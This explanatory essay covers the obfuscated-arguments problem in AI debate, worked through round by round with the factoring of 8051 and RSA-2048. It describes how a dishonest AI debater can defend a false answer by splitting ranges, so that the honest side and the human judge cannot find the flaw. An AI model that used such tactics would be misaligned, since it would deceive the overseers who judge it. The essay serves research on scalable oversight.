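# Why a dishonest debater need not know where its own argument's flaw lies

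## How a debate is supposed to expose a lie

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a weaker judge, usually a human, decides which wins. The designers expect the system with the correct answer (the honest debater) to win by showing the judge what is wrong with the other side's argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a kind of lie that defeats this expectation. The dishonest debater knows that its answer is false but cannot tell which step of its own argument is wrong. The honest debater has no practical way of finding the mistake either, though it knows there is one.

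### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit on human feedback. People can train a system by demonstrating a task or, if they can't do it themselves, by judging the result, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out those flaws, but a person may be unable to tell whether its objection is sound. Somebody then has to point out flaws in the objection, and so on. The paper turned this regress into a game.

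Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side gains exactly what the other loses. The transcripts are used mainly to provide reward during training. The hope is that a system trained long enough to win such debates will give correct answers, so that users can take its opening answer and skip the debate.

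Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything relevant to the choice. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of all the points and counterpoints, which may be far too large for anyone to read. The debate follows one path through that tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who can't evaluate a single move can still count the score at the end of a game between two strong players and learn something about which of them chose better.

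In *Writeup*, a report on experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 with people as the debaters, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found that in free conversation the dishonest side could dodge questions and steer the discussion away from its weak points. The team therefore introduced a structure called recursive debate. A debater supports a claim with a few subclaims (a decomposition), the debaters settle on one disputed subclaim, and the next round concerns only that subclaim. The process ends at a leaf, a subclaim small enough to put to the judge directly. A flaw in such an argument is either a false subclaim or a step in which the subclaims do not support the claim above them.

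What makes all this worth trying is a conjecture that Irving and colleagues put at the centre of their proposal: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A worked example by Barnes and colleagues shows why one might believe it. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. Written out in full, the argument could run like this:

- There are 9 primes up to 20. (False)
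  - There are 5 primes up to 10. (False)
    - There are 3 primes up to 5. (True)
    - There are 2 primes above 5 and up to 10. (False)
  - There are 4 primes from 11 to 20. (True)

The sums are right, so the lie must be in one of the counts. The honest debater sees that 2, 3, 5 and 7 are the only primes up to 10 and sends the debate into that branch. In the next round it picks the claim about the numbers from 6 to 10. The judge checks those five numbers, finds that only 7 is prime, and awards the debate to the honest side without counting the primes up to 20.

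If the honest debater had challenged the claim about 11 to 20 instead, the judge would have found 11, 13, 17 and 19, just as the dishonest debater said. The dishonest debater would then have won with a false answer.

The same zooming-in can work on less tidy material, such as software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one AI system submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. A human can check that in a minute without understanding the rest of the code. Every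 move depends on the reviewer having a good idea of where the bug is.

### What the mathematics assumes about the debaters

Irving and colleagues supported the conjecture with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists usually treat such algorithms as feasible to run. They then showed that for any problem in the class PSPACE, one can choose such a judge so that optimal play over a polynomial number of steps yields the correct answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time.

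That is a very large amplification of the judge. Working alone, a polynomial-time judge can answer only problems solvable in polynomial time. If a single AI system hands it solutions to check, it reaches the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify once somebody has found them. With two debaters, each further exchange adds a layer to the question. Write q for the question, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the successive statements, and H for the judge's verdict. Alice has a winning strategy when

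∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge says yes. Formulas of this shape with polynomially many layers capture exactly PSPACE. Complexity theorists had studied contests of this kind, under other names, since the early 1980s.

The paper's own illustration is a larger version of the prime-counting tree. Alice states how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰ and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After about 200 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has then checked a claim about roughly 10⁶⁰ numbers with a couple of hundred additions and one primality test.

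Bob's task is much harder. To name the false half, he needs the true count for one of the halves, and finding it is a problem nearly as large as the original. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers of n bits, or about 10³⁰ steps here. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 40,000 years.

The theorem is unaffected by this because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and limits only the judge. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies, did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and conceded that no practical system can achieve optimal play. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest strategy in the original framework may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential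 number of steps. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Beth Barnes called the assumption of unlimited computing power "totally unreasonable".

Barnes and Christiano describe why people hoped the result would carry over to real systems. A trained model might hold a compact representation of a problem that lets it avoid a chain of reasoning that would be exponentially long in human terms, and a debate might let it spell out only the disputed parts for the judge. By the end of 2020 they considered this overly optimistic. They argue that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. In the terms of the analogy, debate can then settle only problems in a class called MA, rather than all of PSPACE. In MA, one party writes out an entire proof of polynomial length, and a polynomial-time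 checker that can use some randomness verifies it.

### Knowing that an argument fails, and knowing where

With unlimited computing power, a debater who knows that an answer is false can always work out where the argument for it goes wrong. With limited power these come apart, and it helps to separate three things that a debater may know:

- that the answer is false,
- that the argument for it therefore contains a flaw,
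- where the flaw is.

If every leaf of an argument were true and every step valid, the answer would be true as well. A false answer therefore means the argument has a flaw somewhere. This inference is just as easy for an argument of ten billion steps as for one of ten, but it doesn't show where the flaw is.

Barnes played both sides of a practice debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had a higher pressure and so a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw. Since she was arguing with herself, the dishonest side didn't know where the flaw was either.

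The protocol only makes use of knowledge about where a flaw is. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, two systems debate a proof thousands of pages long, and Alice opens by claiming that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. The rest of the debate narrows that dispute to a single inference that a human can check. If Alice had said only that the proof was wrong somewhere, she would not have identified a branch of the argument to examine. She could pick branches at random, but if each claim splits in two and only one of the final claims is false, her chance of reaching it halves at every split and is about one in a million after 20 splits.

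Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used, an argument stands if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it, so an honest debater loses by guessing wrong about where the flaw is. Letting the dishonest side force a draw would also be a serious problem. Barnes told Filan that she worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that keeps ending in draws is unusable.

An honest debater might try to learn the location of the flaw from its dishonest opponent. Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to be equally strong, and suggested giving each one access to the other's activations, the internal values that a neural network computes while producing an output. They wrote that this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The qualification matters because an honest debater that reads its opponent's activations can learn that the opponent disbelieves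 its own answer, but can learn where the flaw is only if the opponent knows.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's name for an argument that exploits this gap is an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, and three conditions hold:

1. A small number of flawed steps is what makes the argument invalid.
2. The argument is so large that a debater is unlikely to hit on a flaw by working through it in any naive way.
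3. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater's best reply is that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

An honest debater can still expose a flaw in a very large argument if flaws are common enough to find by checking subclaims at random, or if it knows where to look. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument more strictly, as one with a flaw that is computationally intractable for both debaters to find, so that even a clever search within their computing limits would fail. Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration, a claim that a huge number nobody can factor has no prime factors, is meant to be hard in this sense. For an argument about physics, one can usually say only that nobody in the debate found the flaw, not that finding it was intractable.

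Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with pointing out, several years earlier, that optimal play is sometimes computationally intractable and that debate might then fail. The OpenAI report on the 2019 experiments also has a section on the "long computation problem". In one example, the debaters disagree about whether any string of bits satisfies some condition. The honest debater has a general argument that such a string exists. The dishonest debater divides the possible strings into groups and claims that each group contains no such string. Neither debater knows an actual string that satisfies the condition, so the honest debater cannot say which of these claims is false.

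Another case in the same report is also a debate about counting primes, but the debaters have limited computing power. They can count exactly on small intervals and have to estimate on large ones, though both know the true total. The dishonest debater overstates that total by, say, 8, estimates the two halves, and raises both estimates until they add up to the false figure. The honest debater has only the same estimates, so it picks a half at random, and that half contains about half of the error. After three such choices, the error falls from 8 to about 1. If many more splits remain, the count for the final interval will probably be correct, and the judge will find nothing wrong.

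In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano added that such arguments do not require a special mathematical problem. People debating physics questions in ordinary language could often construct them, and the results looked much like honest arguments. The evidence for that was informal. Barnes told Filan a few months later that the team had written and looked over a number of such arguments, but had not established the point in a way that should necessarily convince others.

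## The factoring example, round by round

Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscated arguments with a debate on the question "Does RSA-2048 have any prime factors?" Arithmetic works well here because anyone can check a single step exactly, which makes it easy to see who knows what at each point.

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Every other whole number above 1 is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers. If you keep splitting those smaller numbers until only primes remain, you get the original number's prime factors. For example, 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, so its prime factors are 2, 3 and 5.

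RSA-2048 is the product of two very large primes and has 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits. It is named after the RSA encryption system, whose security depends on such products being hard to factor. In the question about RSA-2048, "no prime factors" has to mean no prime factor smaller than the number, since every prime has itself as a prime factor. The dishonest debater is therefore claiming that RSA-2048 is prime, and the honest debater that it is composite.

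### Proving a number composite without a factor

The obvious way to prove that a number is composite is to name a factor. Another way uses a theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. If p is prime, and a is a whole number that p does not divide, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For instance, if p = 7 and a = 2, then 2⁶ = 64 = 9 × 7 + 1.

The same small case shows why this is true. Doubling the numbers from 1 to 6 gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Divided by 7, these leave remainders 2, 4, 6, 1, 3 and 5, which are the numbers from 1 to 6 in a different order. This happens because 7 is prime, and a prime divides a product only if it divides one of the factors. If two of the doubled numbers left the same remainder, 7 would divide their difference, which is 2 times a positive number below 7. But 7 divides neither factor, so the remainders are all different. For the same reason,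 none of them is 0.

The product of the six doubled numbers is 2⁶ × (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6), and it must leave the same remainder as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 alone. Since 7 divides none of those six numbers, we can cancel their product on both sides, so 2⁶ leaves remainder 1. The argument works the same way for any prime p and any a that p does not divide.

To apply Fermat's test to a number n, we pick some a between 1 and n and compute the remainder when aⁿ⁻¹ is divided by n. By the theorem, the remainder is 1 if n is prime, so any other remainder proves that n is composite.

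Take n = 8051 and a = 2. The number 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ has 2,424 digits, but nobody has to write it out. Squaring a power of 2 doubles its exponent, one extra factor of 2 adds 1 to the exponent where needed, and at every step it is enough to keep the remainder on division by 8051:

| Power of 2 | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2² × 2 = 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8² × 2 = 128 | 128 |
| 15 | 128² × 2 = 32,768 | 564 |
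| 31 | 564² × 2 = 636,192 | 163 |
| 62 | 163² = 26,569 | 2416 |
| 125 | 2416² × 2 = 11,674,112 | 162 |
| 251 | 162² × 2 = 52,488 | 4182 |
| 503 | 4182² × 2 = 34,978,248 | 4704 |
| 1006 | 4704² = 22,127,616 | 3468 |
| 2012 | 3468² = 12,027,024 | 6881 |
| 4025 | 6881² × 2 = 94,696,322 | 460 |
| 8050 | 460² = 211,600 | 2274 |

The last remainder is 2274, not 1, so 8051 is composite. The calculation proves that a factor exists but doesn't show what it is. For RSA-2048, the same procedure takes about two thousand squarings of 617-digit numbers, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second.

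A remainder of 1 does not prove that n is prime, because some composite numbers also pass. The number 341 = 11 × 31 passes with a = 2, and 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes with every a that shares no factor with it. The Miller–Rabin test can detect such composites. It writes n − 1 as an odd number doubled one or more times, raises a to that odd number, and then squares repeatedly, checking the remainder at each step. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1, so if any other remainder squares to 1, n is composite. With n = 561 and a = 2, the remainders are 263, 166, 67 and 1, so 561 is composite because 67 squares to 1 and is neither 1 nor 560.

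Here the 67 also leads to a factor, because 561 divides 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 and so must share a factor with 66. This can happen only when n passes Fermat's test with the chosen a. The number 8051 fails the test with a = 2, so the test doesn't lead to a factor in this way.

In their version of the example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give both debaters the Miller–Rabin test, so both can be confident that a factor exists. For any composite number, at least three quarters of the possible choices of the test's base, *a*, show that it is composite, so the probability that twenty independent choices all fail to do so is at most about one in a trillion.

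### No factor below X, no factor above X

In Barnes and Christiano's debate, the honest side runs a primality test and offers a proof that the test is reliable. To argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, the dishonest side picks a number X and claims that no prime below X divides RSA-2048 and that no prime above X does. The conclusion follows from these two claims, apart from the case of X itself, which one division can rule out. The flaw must therefore be in the claims. According to Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater can only respond that at least one claim must be wrong, but that it isn't sure which.

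According to a footnote in the post, X should be a number at which the debaters consider the two claims about equally likely to be true. If X were 10, the first claim would almost certainly be true, and the honest debater would know to challenge the second. To choose a suitable X, the dishonest debater needs a rough idea of how large the factors of such a number tend to be, but it doesn't need to know anything about the factors of this particular number.

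Barnes gave Filan a cruder version in 2021, in which the dishonest debater announces that RSA-2048 has no factors, "because, look, my opponent can't tell you what the factors are". Filan objected that one can efficiently determine whether a number is prime, and Barnes agreed. The version with X works better in a debate because it has the form of a real argument. It gives the judge two claims that together imply the answer, and the dishonest debater can defend either claim by splitting it again. In this range splitting, the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into intervals and denies that any of them contains a factor.

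### Why the claim should stop at the square root

The original wording has a small problem. If N is the product of two different primes, one is always smaller than the square root of N and the other larger. If both were larger, their product would be more than N, and if both were smaller, it would be less.

The square root of 8051 is about 89.7. Suppose the dishonest debater sets X = 90 and claims that 8051 has no prime factor less than 90 and none greater than 90. Both claims are false, so the honest debater can challenge either one and be right.

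Choosing a different X doesn't help. If X is 50, the honest debater knows that the second claim is false, because N must have a prime factor above 89.7. If X is 200, it knows that the first claim is false, because N must also have a prime factor below 89.7. For someone who knows that N is a product of two primes, the two claims can be equally likely to be true only when both are certain to be false. Taken literally, the footnote's condition does not produce the situation that Barnes and Christiano describe, because the honest debater can always name a false half in the first round.

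The damage is mostly limited to that round. With X = 90, the debate moves to one side of the square root, where there is only one prime factor. Each later split puts that factor in one of the two halves, and the honest debater again doesn't know which.

Limiting the opening claim to factors up to the square root fixes this problem. The dishonest debater then claims that 8051 has no factor from 2 to 89, which would make it prime, since every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Because 8051 is the product of two different primes, exactly one number from 2 to 89 divides it. Whenever the dishonest debater splits a range that contains this number, exactly one of the two new claims is false.

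This pattern depends on the number having only two prime factors. A number such as 60 has factors throughout the range from 2 to its square root, so when the range is split, the claims about both halves are often false. An RSA number has only one factor in that range, which makes it about as bad for the honest debater as a composite number can be.

### 8051 in seven rounds

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest around 1960, before pocket calculators, that gave him five minutes to factor 8051. He was sure he could try every divisor up to about 90 in that time. But he suspected there was a clever shortcut, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late, and missed the problem.

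Suppose both debaters have run Fermat's test and know that 8051 is composite, but have no time left to search for a factor. (The test saves little work here, since a search would only have to try the 24 primes below 90, but it saves an enormous amount with 617-digit numbers.) The judge is willing to do one division at the end. Suppose also that the judge relies on the debaters' arguments, because a judge who already trusted Fermat's test could run it and skip the debate.

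The dishonest debater opens by claiming that 8051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 89. To support this, it splits the range in the middle, at 45, and makes two claims, that there is no factor from 2 to 45 and that there is none from 46 to 89. It would have written the same thing if 8051 had been prime.

The honest debater can truthfully reply that one of the two claims is false and that it doesn't know which. The judge sees two claims about 44 numbers each and can easily check that the two ranges cover everything from 2 to 89, so the step itself is valid. The honest debater has to choose a range. Suppose it guesses right and chooses 46 to 89.

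If it keeps guessing right, the debate runs as follows. The last column gives the reader information that nobody in the debate has.

| Round | Range in dispute | Number written | New claims: no factor in | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–89 | 45 | 2–45, 46–89 | 46–89 |
| 2 | 46–89 | 67 | 46–67, 68–89 | 68–89 |
| 3 | 68–89 | 78 | 68–78, 79–89 | 79–89 |
| 4 | 79–89 | 84 | 79–84, 85–89 | 79–84 |
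| 5 | 79–84 | 81 | 79–81, 82–84 | 82–84 |
| 6 | 82–84 | 83 | 82–83, 84 | 82–83 |
| 7 | 82–83 | 82 | 82, 83 | 83 |

In every round, the dishonest debater splits the range in the middle and claims that neither half contains a factor. It never needs to know anything about the factor to do this. The judge also sees much the same thing each round, a pair of claims about shorter and shorter ranges. Together, the two claims always imply the claim about the range that was split.

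The honest debater's position gets worse. In round 1 it is certain that one of the two claims is false. In round 2 it is no longer certain, because it only guessed that the factor was above 45, and if it guessed wrong, both new claims are true. It can honestly tell the judge only that there is a factor from 2 to 45, from 46 to 67, or from 68 to 89, and the first range is no longer under discussion. With each further guess, the range in dispute becomes less likely to contain a factor.

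The honest debater has to guess in the first five rounds but can work out the last two. In round 5, the remaining candidates are the numbers from 79 to 84. No even number divides 8051, because it is odd, and no multiple of 3 does, because its digits add up to 14, which is not a multiple of 3. That leaves 79 and 83, one in each half, so the honest debater still can't tell which half to choose. It can then rule out 84 in round 6 and 82 in round 7.

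The debate ends at the leaf "83 is not a factor of 8051". The judge divides 8051 by 83 and gets exactly 97, so the claim is false. So is every claim above it in the table, up to the claim that 8051 has no factor from 2 to 89, and the honest debater wins. Pomerance points out that anyone can easily check that a number d is a factor of n, so one can manage quite well without a theorem that the method used to find d works in general. The judge doesn't need to know how the debaters arrived at 83, or that they got there mostly by guesswork.

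Suppose the honest debater instead chooses the range 2–45 in round 1, then narrows it to 24–45, 35–45, 35–40, 35–37 and finally 37. The judge divides 8051 by 37 and gets 217 with a remainder of 22, so 37 is not a factor, as the dishonest debater said. Every claim the dishonest debater has made since the honest debater's first choice has been true, and it wins the debate with a false answer. Of the 88 possible leaves, 87 lead to this result.

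The contest problem did have a shortcut, as Pomerance had suspected. Since 90² = 8100, one can write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always splits into a product:

8051 = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

A debater who spots this knows the factor and can go straight down the table to 83. So when the dishonest debater splits the range for 8051, it relies on its opponent not seeing the trick. The trick works quickly because 83 and 97 are close to the square root of 8051. Only a small fraction of numbers have a divisor that close. With RSA-2048, the dishonest debater has to rely on the honest one having no shortcut of any kind.

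### More intervals, and a 617-digit number

The range can also be split into more than two parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a version in which the dishonest debater divides the numbers from 1 to N into q intervals and claims that N has no factor in any of them. The claim has to leave out 1 and N, which always divide N. The honest debater picks one interval, the dishonest debater divides it into q smaller ones, and so on. If N is a product of two primes, at most two of the q claims are false. If the range again stops at the square root of N, exactly one is false, as in the version with halves.

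With q = 8, the range from 2 to 89 splits into eight intervals of eleven numbers each, and the factor is in the last, 79–89. The next round divides those eleven numbers into intervals of one or two, and a third round separates 83 from its neighbour. The debate takes three rounds instead of seven, but the judge must look at up to eight claims in a round, and the honest debater must find the one false claim among them.

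The square root of RSA-2048 is a little below 2¹⁰²⁴ and has 309 digits. Each round halves the range, so it takes 1,024 rounds to reach a single number. The dishonest debater writes one new number of at most 309 digits in each round, which comes to about 316,000 digits over the whole debate, roughly the number of characters in a short novel. The complete argument, with every range split down to single numbers, would have more than 10³⁰⁷ leaves, but the dishonest debater only has to produce the part its opponent asks about.

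The dishonest debater can also defend its false answer through the whole debate with less computation than a single run of Fermat's test, which proves the answer false. The debater finds the middle of a range 1,024 times, each time by adding two numbers and halving the result. Fermat's test needs about two thousand squarings, each followed by a division, and squaring numbers this long takes far more work than adding them.

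Cutting every range in half isn't quite the best choice of X, though. Pomerance's *Smooth Numbers and the Quadratic Sieve* explains that an RSA number is normally the product of two primes of the same order of magnitude. Suppose that both primes of RSA-2048 have 1,024 binary digits. Each is then at least 2¹⁰²³, which is more than half of RSA-2048's square root. If the dishonest debater began by splitting the range in the middle, the honest debater would know in the first round that the factor had to be in the upper half.

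The footnote's advice is useful here once the claim stops at the square root. The dishonest debater should set X where the smaller prime is equally likely to be on either side, which is well above the middle of the range. It can estimate this point from how people normally build RSA numbers. If it always splits in the middle instead, it gives away only the first few of its 1,024 rounds.

The last rounds are also easier for the honest debater, as they were with 8051. When 40 rounds remain, the range in dispute contains about a trillion numbers, and a computer can try them all. If the factor is among them, the honest debater finds it and can pick the right half in every remaining round. But by then it has made 984 choices, and if any of them was wrong, the search will find nothing.

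## Why naming the false half amounts to factoring the number

The honest debater loses the debate about 8051 if it guesses wrong about which half of a range contains the factor. Barnes and Christiano argue that an honest debater that reliably knew which claim to challenge could factor RSA-2048, so better training could not make a debater reliable at this without also making it able to factor the number. The argument behind this claim is a reduction, a standard tool of complexity theory. A reduction shows that a task is hard by showing that anybody who could do it could also solve a problem that people already believe to be hard.

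### From naming halves to finding the factor

Suppose somebody has built a debater that can always name the false half. Whenever exactly one of two claims about neighbouring ranges is false, this debater picks it out. Anyone with access to it can factor a number N that is the product of two different primes:

1. Start with the range from 2 to the square root of N, which contains exactly one factor.
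2. Split the range in the middle and write down the two claims that neither half contains a factor. Anyone can do this, so no dishonest debater has to take part.
3. Ask the debater which claim is false, and keep that half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a single number is left.
5. Divide N by that number to check the result.

This is an ordinary binary search. For 8051 the answers are upper, upper, upper, lower, upper, lower, upper, which together identify the factor 83 exactly. For RSA-2048 the search takes 1,024 answers, so the debater would find the factor in about 17 minutes at one second per answer, or about six weeks at one hour per answer.

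So if factoring RSA-2048 is computationally intractable, naming the false half in every round must be intractable too. This holds whether the debater calculates its answers explicitly or relies on an intuition that it picked up in training and can't explain, because the procedure uses only the answers.

A single correct answer reveals little, since it halves the range only once and any debater could guess it half the time. Finding the factor requires the debater to keep answering correctly as the range shrinks.

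The reduction also works in the other direction, since a debater that can factor N can name every false half by checking which one contains the factor. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, *Factoring Is Probably Not NPC*, state the same equivalence using the yes-or-no question of whether n has a divisor greater than 1 and at most a. A polynomial-time method for answering this question exists exactly when one exists for finding the smallest prime factor of n.

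The same argument applies to both debaters. If the dishonest debater could always tell which of its two claims was false, one could find the factor by asking it the same 1,024 questions. A dishonest debater that can't factor RSA-2048 therefore doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is, and reading its activations won't reveal the location. A debater that made the number itself by multiplying two primes would know which of its claims were false, so the example needs a number that came from somebody else.

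### Being right most of the time

A debater that flips a coin in every round reaches 83, a factor of 8051, with probability 1/128, because getting there takes seven splits. If it works out the last two rounds, as in the earlier example, its chance rises to 1/32. For RSA-2048, coin flips succeed with probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴.

A debater might do better than a coin without being perfect. If its errors in different rounds are independent, its chance of reaching the factor is its accuracy per round multiplied by itself 1,024 times:

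| Accuracy per round | Chance of 1,024 correct choices |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹ |
| 90% | about 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 99% | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 99.9% | about 36% |
| 99.93% | about 50% |

Even a debater that picks the right branch nine times out of ten would lose essentially every debate of this length. To win half of them, it can make only about one mistake per 1,500 choices.

If factoring is intractable, then some imperfect debaters are ruled out as well as perfect ones. Suppose a debater is right 90% of the time and makes fresh, independent errors each time it answers the same question. Asking each question 21 times and taking the majority answer would give a wrong result only about once in 700,000 questions. The search would then find the factor with a probability above 99.8%, after about 21,500 questions in total. Even 51% accuracy would be enough with tens of thousands of repetitions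 per round. So if factoring is intractable, no feasible debater can be right even 51% of the time in every round, unless repetition doesn't remove its errors. For example, it might give the same wrong answer every time it sees a particular split.

If a debater making new random choices each time could find the factor and win one debate in a thousand, it would factor the number after about a thousand attempts, since one division shows whether an attempt succeeded. An honest debater's chance of winning must therefore be too small for any feasible number of repetitions to help. Training that rewards the winner would reward the false answer practically every time.

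### Half of the digits are enough

When only 40 rounds remain, a computer can try every number that is left, but the debaters can stop guessing much earlier. Coppersmith (1996) proved in *Finding a Small Root of a Bivariate Integer Equation* that anyone who knows the leading (1/4) log₂ N binary digits of one prime factor can compute both factors in polynomial time. For RSA-2048 that is 512 digits, or half of a 1,024-digit prime. An earlier method by Rivest and Shamir needed (1/3) log₂ N digits, or about 683.

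The number 8051 is small enough to show the idea. In binary, 83 is 1010011. Suppose somebody knows only that the smaller prime has seven binary digits and begins with 1010. It then lies between 80 and 87, so we can write it as 80 + x, with x from 0 to 7. Dividing 8051 by 80 and by 87 shows that the other prime lies between 93 and 100, so we can write it as 92 + y, with y from 1 to 8. Their product has to be 8051:

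(80 + x)(92 + y) = 8051, which simplifies to 92x + 80y + xy = 691.

The solution is x = 3 and y = 5, which gives 83 × 97. Here one can try all eight values of x. When half the digits of a 1,024-digit prime are missing, x has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible values, far too many to try.

Coppersmith's method finds x without trying every possible value. It multiplies the equation by various powers of x and y, which gives many equations that the same x and y must satisfy. It then treats each product of powers, such as xy or x²y, as a separate unknown. Because the true x and y are small compared with the numbers in these equations, lattice basis reduction can produce one more equation that they must satisfy. One can then use the original equation and the new one to eliminate y, solve for x, and get the rest of the prime.

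The result is a theorem, and Coppersmith applied it to a variant of RSA in which part of each user's number encodes the user's identity. The method of building these numbers reveals slightly more than (1/4) log₂ N leading bits of one prime, so anybody can work out the rest.

In a debate about RSA-2048, the honest debater learns roughly one more leading binary digit of the factor with each correct choice. After 512 correct choices, the range in dispute contains at most about 2⁵¹² numbers, few enough for Coppersmith's theorem to apply. Both debaters can then compute the factor, so the honest one can choose correctly in every remaining round. If this computation finds no factor in the range, an earlier choice was wrong and the honest debater has lost.

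It may take a few more rounds in practice, because the calculation is much easier when the debater knows more digits. The lattice in Coppersmith's proof has about 250 dimensions if the debater knows only four digits more than half, but fewer than 30 if it knows about 40 more.

This improves the honest debater's odds, but they are still too low to be useful. A debater guessing by coin flip now has to be right 512 times, which happens with probability 2⁻⁵¹², or about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. At 90% accuracy per round the chance is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, and an even chance still requires about 99.86% accuracy. The theorem also strengthens the reduction, because a debater that could name the false half in just the first 512 rounds could factor the number. Finding the flaw is therefore intractable in the upper half of the tree, where the ranges are enormous.

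The dishonest debater could probably postpone the moment when guessing stops. It could split by a binary digit of its choice instead of by size, claiming, for example, that no factor has a 0 as its 700th digit and that none has a 1 there. Together the claims still cover every possible factor. The honest debater's correct guesses would then give it digits scattered across the prime, with many gaps between them. Herrmann and May, in *Solving Linear Equations Modulo Divisors*, describe a method for factoring with known digits in arbitrary positions, which needs about 70% of them, or roughly 710 of 1,024. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of gaps, so enough gaps would make it impractical. The method also relies on an assumption that Herrmann and May tested in experiments but did not prove.

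### What each task costs

The dishonest debater has to write splits, while an honest debater that wants to be sure of winning has to factor the number. The table gives rough counts of the elementary operations needed for each task and for a run of Fermat's test, assuming an ordinary 64-bit processor and simple methods of arithmetic.

| Task for RSA-2048 | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Write one split | 30 |
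| Write all 1,024 splits in a debate | 30,000 |
| Run Fermat's test once | 4 million |
| Factor with the number field sieve | 10³⁵ |

The number field sieve is the best known method for factoring large numbers of this kind on ordinary computers. The last row comes from the usual estimate of its running time,

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

which leaves out a correction that is hard to pin down for any particular N, so the result could be off by several powers of ten. At a billion billion steps a second, 10³⁵ steps would take about three billion years.

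The gap widens quickly for longer numbers. Doubling the number of digits doubles both the number of rounds in a debate and the length of the numbers in each round, so the dishonest debater does about four times as much work. By the same formula, the number field sieve takes about a trillion times as long.

Better algorithms have greatly reduced the work of factoring, though. The Maryland slides compare four methods for a number with L binary digits, ignoring constants. Trying every divisor up to the square root takes about 2^(L/2) steps, Pollard's rho method about 2^(L/4), the quadratic sieve 2^(√L), and the number field sieve 2^(∛L). These expressions show how the work grows with L, but they can't estimate the steps needed for a single number. For RSA-2048, the number field sieve expression gives fewer than 7,000 steps, which is far too low. The slides also note that these running times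 lack proofs.

### Why the hardness is an assumption

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write only that no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. The reduction is a proof, but its conclusion depends on factoring being intractable.

A famous prediction shows how such an assumption can fail. In the 1870s, the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. According to the Maryland slides, Lehmer factored the number in 1903, and Golomb showed in 1996 that people could have done it by hand with the mathematics of Jevons's own day. The factors are 89,681 and 96,079. They are close enough together that the difference-of-squares trick for 8051 finds them on the 56th try:

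92,880² − 3,199² = 8,616,460,799.

Jevons chose a number with a weakness he didn't notice. People who generate RSA numbers avoid this weakness, but they can only avoid the weaknesses they know about.

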